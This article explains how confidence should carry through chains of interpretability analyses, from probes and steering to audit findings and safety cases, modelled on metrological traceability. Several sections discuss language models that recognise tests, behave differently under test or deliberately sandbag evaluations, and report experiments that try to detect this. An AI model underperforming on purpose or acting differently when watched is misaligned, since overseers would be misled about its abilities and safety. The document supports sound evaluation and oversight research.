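# Carrying validation status through chains of interpretability analyses

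## Probes, steering and the metrology model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings, as well as its outputs, to find out what the model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Most current work concerns large language models. Developers and auditors have begun to use the results in arguments about whether a model is safe. These arguments usually chain several analyses together, each taking the previous result as given. Anyone building or judging such an argument needs to know how much of the confidence justified by the first analysis still holds at the last. Metrology, the science of measurement, has an established way to handle a similar problem for weights, lengths and temperatures.

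An invented example shows the difficulty. A team wants to know whether a language model refuses harmful requests only because it recognises that it is in a test. The team trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state to distinguish 500 prompts that look like tests from 500 that look like ordinary use. On fresh prompts from the same collection, the classifier scores a random test prompt above a random ordinary one 97% of the time. The team then takes the direction the classifier learned and subtracts it from the model's internal state while the model responds to harmful requests. The model refuses as often as before. An auditor records that the refusals do not depend on the model recognising a test, and months later the developer cites this finding as evidence that the refusals seen in testing will continue after release.

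The 97% is the only validation, and it covers only the sorting of prompts. Nobody checked whether subtracting the direction stops the model from recognising a test. The refusal rate would stay the same if refusals had nothing to do with recognition, but also if the model held the same information in other directions that the team didn't subtract. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions* (2026) argues more generally that a null effect in a removal experiment can come from a distributed representation and doesn't necessarily mean that the structure is absent.

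Such gaps appear to be common. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found, in each model tested, that the direction that best reads a concept is not the one that best changes the model's behaviour. In a sweep across layers for truthfulness and sentiment, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. It attributes this to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The problem is more serious in a chain of analyses than in a paper read on its own, because the next team may well build on the stronger reading.

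### The interpretability terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes vectors (lists of numbers), called *activations*, that represent the context so far. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the representation that passes from layer to layer is called the *residual stream*. Most of the methods discussed here read or alter it.

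A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and its score is the weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect; the probe in the example has 0.97. A high value means that the activations contain something that separates the two groups, but doesn't show what it is.

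A *concept direction* is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The weights of a trained probe are one candidate. The other common choice is a difference of means. Given N pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows the concept and the other does not, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) writes the direction at a given layer as

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two texts of pair i. This is just the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is no harder.

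*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The usual operation on an activation h is

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With v = (2, −1) and α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5), and the remaining layers compute from the altered value. What comes out therefore depends on more than v. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the effect of a fixed vector varies with the state it meets and with the computation that follows.

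The same vector can be used both to classify and to steer. Marks and Tegmark took the difference of means, which other researchers had introduced for steering, and used it to classify true and false statements. It did worse than an ordinary probe on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and about as well on the larger models. This double use is convenient, but it also leads people to treat a vector validated for one use as validated for the other, although each use needs its own test. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat successful steering as evidence that a representation influences behaviour. They warn against reading it as an explanation of the mechanism, because the intervention may shift several features at once or act through an unintended pathway.

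An *audit* is an investigation of whether a particular model has a property of concern, ending in a stated finding. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A *link* is one inference from a result to the next claim that depends on it. The chain in the example has three links: from the probe to the steering result, from the steering result to the audit finding, and from the audit finding to the safety case.

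The *validation status* of a result is what someone has tested about it, under which conditions, against which reference, and with what outcome. The probe in the example has a complete status. It separates test-like from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, measured on fresh prompts from the same collection against the team's own labels. The steering result has no comparable status. The team measured a refusal rate, but its description of the experiment as "removing recognition of a test" depends entirely on the probe.

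### Traceability in metrology

A shop's scale is checked against a weight, which was itself checked against a better weight, and so on back to the definition of the kilogram. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), calls this *metrological traceability*. Under entry 2.41, a measurement result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, and every calibration in the chain adds to the result's uncertainty. Traceability in this sense is a property of a result, so even a good instrument in a good laboratory can produce an untraceable one.

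JCGM defines *calibration* in two steps. The operator first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the known values of measurement standards, including the uncertainties of both, and then uses that relation to turn later indications into results. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) works through the case of a balance that reads wrong by a fixed offset. As an illustration, if a standard weight has a certificate value of 100.0000 g and the balance shows 100.0004 g, the operator takes the offset to be 0.4 mg and subtracts it from every later reading. If the standard really weighs 100.0001 g, the true offset is 0.3 mg, and every later result is 0.1 mg too light. Repeating the later weighings will not reveal the error, because it entered during calibration. Mislabelled prompts in a probe's training set could similarly introduce an error into the direction the probe learns,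 and then into every steering experiment that uses that direction.

A *reference standard* is something of accepted value used to check an instrument. JCGM's entry 5.6, *reference measurement standard*, is narrower and covers the standard that an organisation or site designates for calibrating its other standards. A standard need not be exact. One of the examples in JCGM's entry 5.1, *measurement standard*, is a 1 kg standard with an uncertainty of 3 µg. According to a note in the same entry, this uncertainty is always a component of any result obtained with the standard.

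A *calibration hierarchy* is a sequence of calibrations from a reference to the final measuring system, in which each calibration depends on the outcome of the one before. According to a note in JCGM's entry 2.40, uncertainty necessarily increases along the sequence. Metrologists track this uncertainty with an *uncertainty budget*, a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and how they combine.

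### A chain of weights

Suppose a laboratory checks the working weight it uses daily against a better laboratory weight, which a national institute checks against the national standard. The figures below are invented, and each is a standard uncertainty, meaning the standard deviation of the error that the step may introduce.

| Step | Uncertainty added (mg) | Combined uncertainty so far (mg) |
|---|---|---|
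| Value of the national standard | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Laboratory weight compared with national standard | 0.03 | 0.032 |
| Working weight compared with laboratory weight | 0.10 | 0.105 |

If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the combined uncertainty is the root of the sum, the simplest case of a more general propagation formula:

u = √(0.10² + 0.03² + 0.01²) = √0.011 ≈ 0.105 mg

The total is only slightly larger than its largest part. Halving the 0.03 mg would reduce the total to 0.102 mg, which is hardly worth the effort, whereas halving the 0.10 mg would reduce it to 0.059 mg. A budget therefore helps a laboratory decide where to spend effort. It also shows that a link can be necessary even when its entry is small. Removing the national standard's 0.01 mg from the sum leaves a total of about 0.104 mg, but if nobody had made the comparison with the national standard, the laboratory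 would know only that its two weights agree with each other.

Inherited uncertainty can be the largest part of the total. EA (2022), the European accreditation body's guide to uncertainty in calibration, gives an uncertainty budget for a 10 kg weight compared with a reference standard. The standard's own certificate contributes 22.5 mg. Possible drift since the standard's last calibration contributes 8.66 mg, the repeatability of the comparison 14.4 mg, and two smaller effects (air buoyancy, and eccentric loading together with magnetism) 5.77 mg each. The combined uncertainty is 29.2 mg. A laboratory that took the certificate's value as exact and counted only the other contributions would get about 18.7 mg, understating its uncertainty by more than a third. The safety case in the opening example treats the probe and the steering result as this laboratory treats the certificate's value.

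### Three rules and their standing

For interpretability, the model offers three rules.

In metrology, every link has a written record. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* remarks that it is unusual for a scientific definition to include paperwork, and explains that somebody has to be able to audit each stage. A record for the steering link in the example would give at least the layer, the value of α, the prompts, and the check showing that the model no longer recognized a test. Writing this record would have exposed the problem, because there was no such check.

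Every link adds uncertainty. A safety-case claim that rests only on an audit finding cannot be firmer than that finding. The developer may well have other evidence for the claim, such as behaviour observed after a limited release, and this can raise confidence in it. That evidence forms a separate branch with its own links to record. The VIM allows branched chains, and JCGM recommends that the effort spent tracing each input be proportional to its contribution to the result.

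The definition of traceability requires an unbroken chain, so a result with a missing link is not traceable, however strong the evidence at one end. In the example, the chain breaks immediately after the probe. The 0.97 supports only the probe's sorting of prompts, though the audit finding may still be true. According to a note to the definition, traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody has made a mistake, so even a fully recorded chain may end in a finding too uncertain to use.

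Applying these rules to interpretability is a proposal that needs testing. One problem is that the field has nothing like a national kilogram. The nearest thing to a certified weight may be a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to have a known property so that they can check methods for finding it. Another problem is that no standard yet requires such a chain. Accreditation bodies that belong to EA must follow its uncertainty guide, but Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability has no standardised system for auditing its experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them incomparable. Metrologists insist on traceability largely to prevent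 this, because results can't be compared without a common reference. Lan and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a system that traces each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on, which is close to the rule about written records.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for medical AI, arguing that the VIM's concepts apply directly to these systems and that the standard guide to measurement uncertainty suits their multi-stage design. Metrologists have also shown some interest. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) report that a workshop on AI in November 2025 concluded that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology and that uncertainty is relevant to AI classification tasks.

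The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) may suit audit findings better than the third. These findings often classify a model as having a property or not, and the third edition offers little for classifications. The draft, which went to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on them, with entries for their calibration, uncertainty and traceability.

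## Stating the final claim and splitting it into links

A calibration chain ends in a stated quantity, such as the mass of one particular weight, and the laboratory knows which quantity that is before it calibrates anything. An interpretability team, however, can easily find a direction, notice that it does something, and only later look for a safety claim that it might support. The team can better judge what its early results are worth if it writes down the final claim first and works backwards to every inference the claim needs.

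### Working backwards

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this order of work argument-based validity, an approach to test scores that it takes from Kane. Researchers first specify the inference they want to draw from a score, then gather support for it. The more general the inference, the more support it needs.

The developer in the opening example claimed that the refusals seen in testing will continue after release. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, and this one hardly is until the developer names the model version, the kinds of request, the period, and a refusal rate that would count against it. Working backwards from the claim then gives a list of conditions:

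1. The refusals will continue if recognising a test makes no difference to them, and neither does anything else that changes at release, such as longer conversations.
2. Recognising a test makes no difference if the model refused as often once it had stopped recognising tests, and if the experiment could have detected a fall.
3. The model stopped recognising tests if the direction held everything that it uses to recognise them.
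4. The direction concerns recognition at all if the probe reads that, rather than the layout of test prompts.

The developer has some evidence for the fourth condition and part of the second. Even the evidence for the fourth is weak, because the probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting layout rather than recognition.

Even with evidence for every condition, the conclusion may not follow. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported inferences may fail to join because the first establishes something other than what the second assumes. Reynolds proposes describing both sides of each join by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Where a field differs, the argument needs further evidence to connect the two sides. In one hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of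 legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a legal research application. Both figures can be true while a fifth of the final memos omit a controlling precedent, because neither study counted omissions.

Matching fields aren't always enough either. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of all defects, but the models with the highest benchmark scores mostly make the defects that lawyers miss. The 90% figure then overstates the share of those models' defects that lawyers catch. Reynolds also notes that direct evidence from the target setting can replace a chain. For example, a developer who can measure refusals during a limited release may not need the probe.

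### Five kinds of claim

A sentence such as "the model represents being tested" can express several claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information can be read out of the activations. A classifier that succeeds on new examples supports this claim if simpler explanations have been ruled out. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and chat messages. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation, so it was mostly detecting the format.

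The claim that a model uses information is stronger than the claim that its activations carry it, and the philosophical literature distinguishes the two. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes Harding's criteria for a representation, which require both that the activations bear information about a property and that the system uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that Harding ties use to a particular task, so a model might use the same information for one task and not for another. To support a claim of use, researchers remove the information and check that performance drops more than when they remove something else of the same size.

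Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this where the right answer is known. They trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. A probe could read nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the depth direction did not lower the harder models' accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance help to compute where the attention goes, so these results don't show that the model doesn't use depth. The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can also be large in a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026),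 in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found only about 12% overlap between the features that a truth probe reads most and those the model's answer is most sensitive to.

The claim that changing the information changes behaviour is about what an outside edit can do, which may differ from what the model does when left alone. The evidence for it is a steering experiment in which the chosen direction has a larger effect than random directions of the same size and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Lee and colleagues warn that many steered features affect several behaviours at once or have inconsistent effects on similar inputs.

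Extending any of these claims to other inputs requires separate evidence, either from those inputs or from a tested reason to think the difference doesn't affect the result. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text, which failed to generalise to web text in the same model.

Claims of absence are the hardest to support. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that any observer can tell internal states apart only as finely as its instrument allows. A probe can therefore show that a distinction is present, but it can show that one is absent only where it gives no two states the same reading. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, so many different states get the same reading. In practice, researchers can usually claim only that there is no effect above a stated size, for the direction and strength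 tested, in an experiment shown to be capable of finding such an effect. The audit finding in the opening example, that refusals do not depend on recognising a test, claims absence without any of these bounds.

### Levels of causal evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, sorts claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

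| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports, for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A correlate with B? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal |

Probing belongs on the first rung and steering on the second. The third is harder to reach because a researcher has to infer from the recorded run everything that determined its outcome, hold that fixed, change one variable, and work out what would have followed. Replacing an activation only makes the change. The other steps need a model of how the internal variables depend on each other, which researchers rarely have. The ladder also has no rung for two of the five kinds of claim, since a result on any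 rung may fail on other inputs, and no rung by itself establishes absence.

Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 50 papers to get their figure of roughly half for overstated claims. For each of 186 claims, they recorded the rung the method could reach and the rung the wording implied. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the third rung. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. A typical two-rung gap was a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". The share fell to 47.0% when the team stopped counting 12 claims as overstated because only a conventional verb or the word "the" had put them above their evidence.

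Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, then coded the same claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the wording's rung, below the team's preset threshold of 0.6 for substantial agreement. All seven agreed on the wording's rung for only 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models, and was 41.9% for Opus 4.5 this time. The models also learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement would not prove them right. Overstatement is evidently common, but "about half" is a rough figure.

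The disagreement arises partly because the field uses verbs loosely. The same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim, although its coding scheme puts "encodes" on the top rung. A chain should avoid such verbs and say what someone did, as in "a probe read X from layer 12" or "adding the direction at layer 12 changed the refusal rate on these prompts". The checklist's other entries are more useful for this purpose. Under them, authors report the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out, the variations tried, and the models and tasks beyond which the claim does not apply.

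### Attention heads that failed a transfer test

Putting a claim on the right rung doesn't settle what it means, because interventions differ. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

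A head was *necessary* if switching it off harmed one kind of task more than the others. It was *decodable* if a simple classifier could read the task from its activation. It was *reversible* if restoring its original activation repaired the damage from switching it off. The *transfer* test moved a head's activation into a different prompt. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. All of these tests except decodability are interventions, so those three sit on the same rung.

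One head in the Qwen model belonged to a set whose removal selectively damaged performance on clock times, and restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Using its activation from another subtraction prompt instead raised it by 1.338, so the head had carried over something broad about the prompt's context rather than addition specifically. Quirke's main comparison lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth.

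The failures don't show that the models lack a movable instruction. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In a follow-up with two-step sums, the model gave the transferred operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.9%. Quirke also tried a vector already known to carry a task. It raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Because the method can miss a known effect under those conditions, a failed transfer there cannot establish that a movable instruction is absent.

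### A worked chain: evaluation awareness and underperformance

An independent researcher's 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, tested several links of a chain much like the opening example. It concerned *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately answers below its ability. If a model sandbags when it recognises a test, its scores will understate how dangerous it is. Developers might hope to fix this by finding the direction for recognising a test and removing it. The final claim would then be that the model's score with the direction removed shows what it can do.

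The researcher took the difference of means between prompts framed as evaluation and prompts framed as deployment. Each question appeared in four versions, which combined the two framings with a benchmark format and a natural one. Only a short phrase marked the framing. A direction that tracked only format could not separate prompts with the same format, so this design answers Devbunova's objection.

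The direction scored an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar framings. On new framings it scored about 0.81, against about 0.64 for controls such as random directions and prompt length. Each layer has its own direction, so these two figures do not validate a single vector. The 0.99 belongs to layer 24, whose direction fell to 0.635 on new framings, no better than the controls. Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.910, 0.898 and 0.865. The write-up gives no layer for the 0.81. A rule fixed before any steering assigned the main steering test to layer 12. Citing the 0.99 in support of that test would combine results about two different objects, a mismatch in the first of Reynolds's fields.

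For steering, the researcher prompted the model to underperform on 300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and varied the strength α from −2 to 2. The criteria, also fixed in advance, required a fairly steady change in the predicted direction, a total swing in accuracy of at least 5 percentage points, and a larger effect than 24 random directions of the same size. At layer 12, accuracy swung −1.77 points, or about five questions. This was in the predicted direction but not clearly larger than the effect of the random directions (p = 0.20). At layer 24, accuracy swung 11.3 points opposite to the prediction, but random directions produced swings as large, so without that comparison someone might have reported a large effect.

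The last test measured whether the direction could pick out the individual questions on which the model underperformed. The researcher counted a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly under an honest prompt and wrongly under the sandbagging one. Over 153 usable questions, the AUROC was 0.542 at layer 24, with a standard error of about 0.05, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 across the layers tested, which is about chance. The researcher also labeled the questions a second way, by adding small random noise to the model's weights and looking for answers that recovered. The two methods agreed on only 82 of the 153 questions, so the labels are doubtful. The researcher concludes that sandbagging may not be well defined for single questions. One or both methods may also label badly. In either case, the test is weak evidence about the direction.

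| Link | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The direction separates familiar framings | AUROC about 0.99 at layer 24 | Supported |
| It separates new framings | 0.898 at layer 12; 0.635 at layer 24 | Supported at layer 12, not at layer 24 |
| Steering changes whether the model recognises a test | No result reported | Untested |
| Steering changes underperformance | −1.77 points at layer 12, against a required 5 | Not supported for α from −2 to 2 |
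| The direction picks out sandbagged questions | AUROC 0.42 to 0.55 | Not supported; labels unreliable |
| With the direction removed, scores show true ability | No direct test | Untested; no support from the links above |

The validation extends only through the second row. The direction at layer 12 is a fair detector of evaluation framing in this model, but the experiment doesn't support using it to correct a test score.

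The result also does not show that recognising a test has no influence on sandbagging. The steering was weak, since the model's output on harmless prompts hardly changed even at full strength. The researcher names a sweep at strengths of 3 and 4 as the next experiment. The sandbagging also came from a prompt, and Quirke's known vector failed when it had to work against an explicit instruction. A model that had learned to sandbag in training might respond differently. A larger model might too, since the cues behind evaluation awareness change with size, according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026).

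Other experiments did find effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, changed behaviour on three tasks by steering at several layers, while random directions had no such effect. But across the 37 open models in their broader study, only 1 of 15 correlations between measures of evaluation awareness was significant, so steering can't necessarily change a model that detects tests well. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering with a direction for recognising the situation changed the behaviour of a model fine-tuned to act differently under test. For sandbagging, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that steering partly uncovered hidden ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small trial on the same model that recovered up to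 about 25% of its true capability. In that trial, features related to sandbagging, deception or evaluation did only slightly better than unrelated ones, so much of the recovery may have come from disturbing the model.

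## Validating the probe or direction

In the sandbagging experiment, the evidence supported only the links about the direction as a detector. This part of a chain usually takes the least compute to test, because most of the checks reuse stored activations. Each check rules out one alternative explanation for a good score.

### New data and simpler classifiers

Testing on *held-out data*, meaning examples kept out of training, rules out a probe that has merely memorised its examples. Related examples should all go into either the training set or the test set. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from models' written reasoning, where one answer yields about 200 closely related activations. They assigned whole questions to either training or testing, because a probe could otherwise have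 scored well by recognising the question.

A test set also stops being held out once someone uses it to choose a probe. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets. For each training set, they picked the layer with the best AUROC on one dataset. They report an AUROC of 0.816 for their main probe on that same dataset, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were stricter with their probes for requests for help with cyberattacks, setting the alarm threshold on one distribution of prompts and measuring errors on others.

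Testing a probe or direction on a different kind of data can rule out reliance on quirks of the original dataset, but only those that the new data lacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and the score of the direction in the sandbagging experiment fell from 0.99 to 0.81 when the framings changed. The wording of the training contrast can matter more than any other factor. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of prompt.

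Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran an unusually broad version of this check. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and took the difference of means for each pair. When they left one language, genre or story-writing model out of the training data and tested on it, the median AUROC stayed above 0.99. Because all the stories came from one pipeline, the researchers also searched real chats and web pages for high-scoring texts. A judge model confirmed at least one real example of every concept. This shows that some top-scoring texts do express the concept, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary text.

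Some shortcuts are present in every dataset, and a simpler classifier can expose them. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning ends in a correct answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both model sizes, while a classifier given only eleven text features, such as the number and length of sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The team had decided beforehand to credit a probe with using the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the classifier's, and the probes fell short of that margin for both model sizes.

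Nguyen and colleagues made similar comparisons. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, but a probe built only from the difference between "Yes" and "No" answers, without any context, scored 0.682. This probe's advantage over guessing was more than half of the main probe's. The remaining gap only partly supports their conclusion that the main probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

Another model's activations can serve the same purpose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866 for a probe that predicts when a 70-billion-parameter model will give a certain kind of response. The same probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a small model that had never produced those responses, so it could have achieved much of its score from information in the prompts.

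### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A team can also reassign the labels at random, then train and test again. If the score stays above chance, the procedure leaks information, perhaps because the same example appears in both training and test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this check for a three-way classification on 13 models. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance.

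Passing this check is necessary, but it proves little about what the probe detects. Shuffling breaks every relation between prompts and labels, including any relation to layout, so the probe that Devbunova showed was detecting format would pass easily. Random directions are also a weak comparison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that they have AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models, but their average would be 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Only the spread of the scores is informative, and here it was narrow.

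Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a more demanding comparison. Their probes read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A high score might mean that ELMo represents grammar, or just that the probe had memorised which words are usually nouns. In their *control task*, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe succeeds only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang then define

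selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes are almost equally accurate, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

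Later work disputed the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the ideal solution, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot hold the information a random task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, so anything the probe has to memorise adds to the total.

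Control tasks remain in use, often in a simpler form. Barez and colleagues describe them as assigning random labels to inputs, without the rule that a repeated word keeps its label. That rule makes the control learnable. Without it, if every input is a different prompt, nothing learned in training helps at test time, and even a powerful probe can't predict the random labels. The control score is then chance by construction, and selectivity is accuracy minus chance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses such a control for an expressive probe, which scored 87.98% on real labels and 28.24% on random ones. The comparison is good evidence against leakage. It can't show whether the probe reads an answer from the activations or computes it, because even a probe that can compute answers can't predict random labels on new prompts.

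For the probe in the opening example, a control that follows the original design would need something that recurs across prompts, such as the template. The team would give each template a random label and apply that label to every prompt made from it. If a probe could predict those labels on new prompts, it could recognise templates, and the team's probe could have reached 0.97 the same way.

### Randomly initialised networks

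In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Testing a probe at each of 80 layers creates the same risk, because about four would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

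*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that interpretability methods also find plausible explanations where there is nothing to find. Researchers have obtained them from networks with random weights using feature attribution, probes, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised versions of the network and calculating

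p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, if four randomised networks match the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none matches, twenty randomised networks are enough to reach p = 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three standard probes, using 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Presumably a random network still preserves enough information about a review's words for a probe to predict its sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only at the middle layers.

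The third probe predicted the location of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The randomised versions kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The figure fell to about 38% after random layers, and was clearly higher than that in the trained model's final layers. The model had therefore learned something about location beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. These models are small, so the results don't show how often probes on current models would fail.

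A probe that fails this test may still be a good detector, since the information is in the activations even if the trained layers did nothing to put it there. But the claim that the model has learned to represent the concept fails. The null also has to suit the method. The paper lists random rotations of the activations among its low-compute alternatives, but these have essentially no effect on a retrained linear probe, because it can rotate its weights to match.

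More recent comparisons vary widely. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features found in random networks and 0.76 to 0.84 for those found in trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72). Good scores on those measures therefore give little support to a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder.

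### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. For a probe, the question might be which label each prompt in a specified collection has, the allowed explanations might be linear classifiers, and the error might be the share of prompts labeled incorrectly. Researchers would then report the result with its uncertainty and a comparison against suitable nulls.

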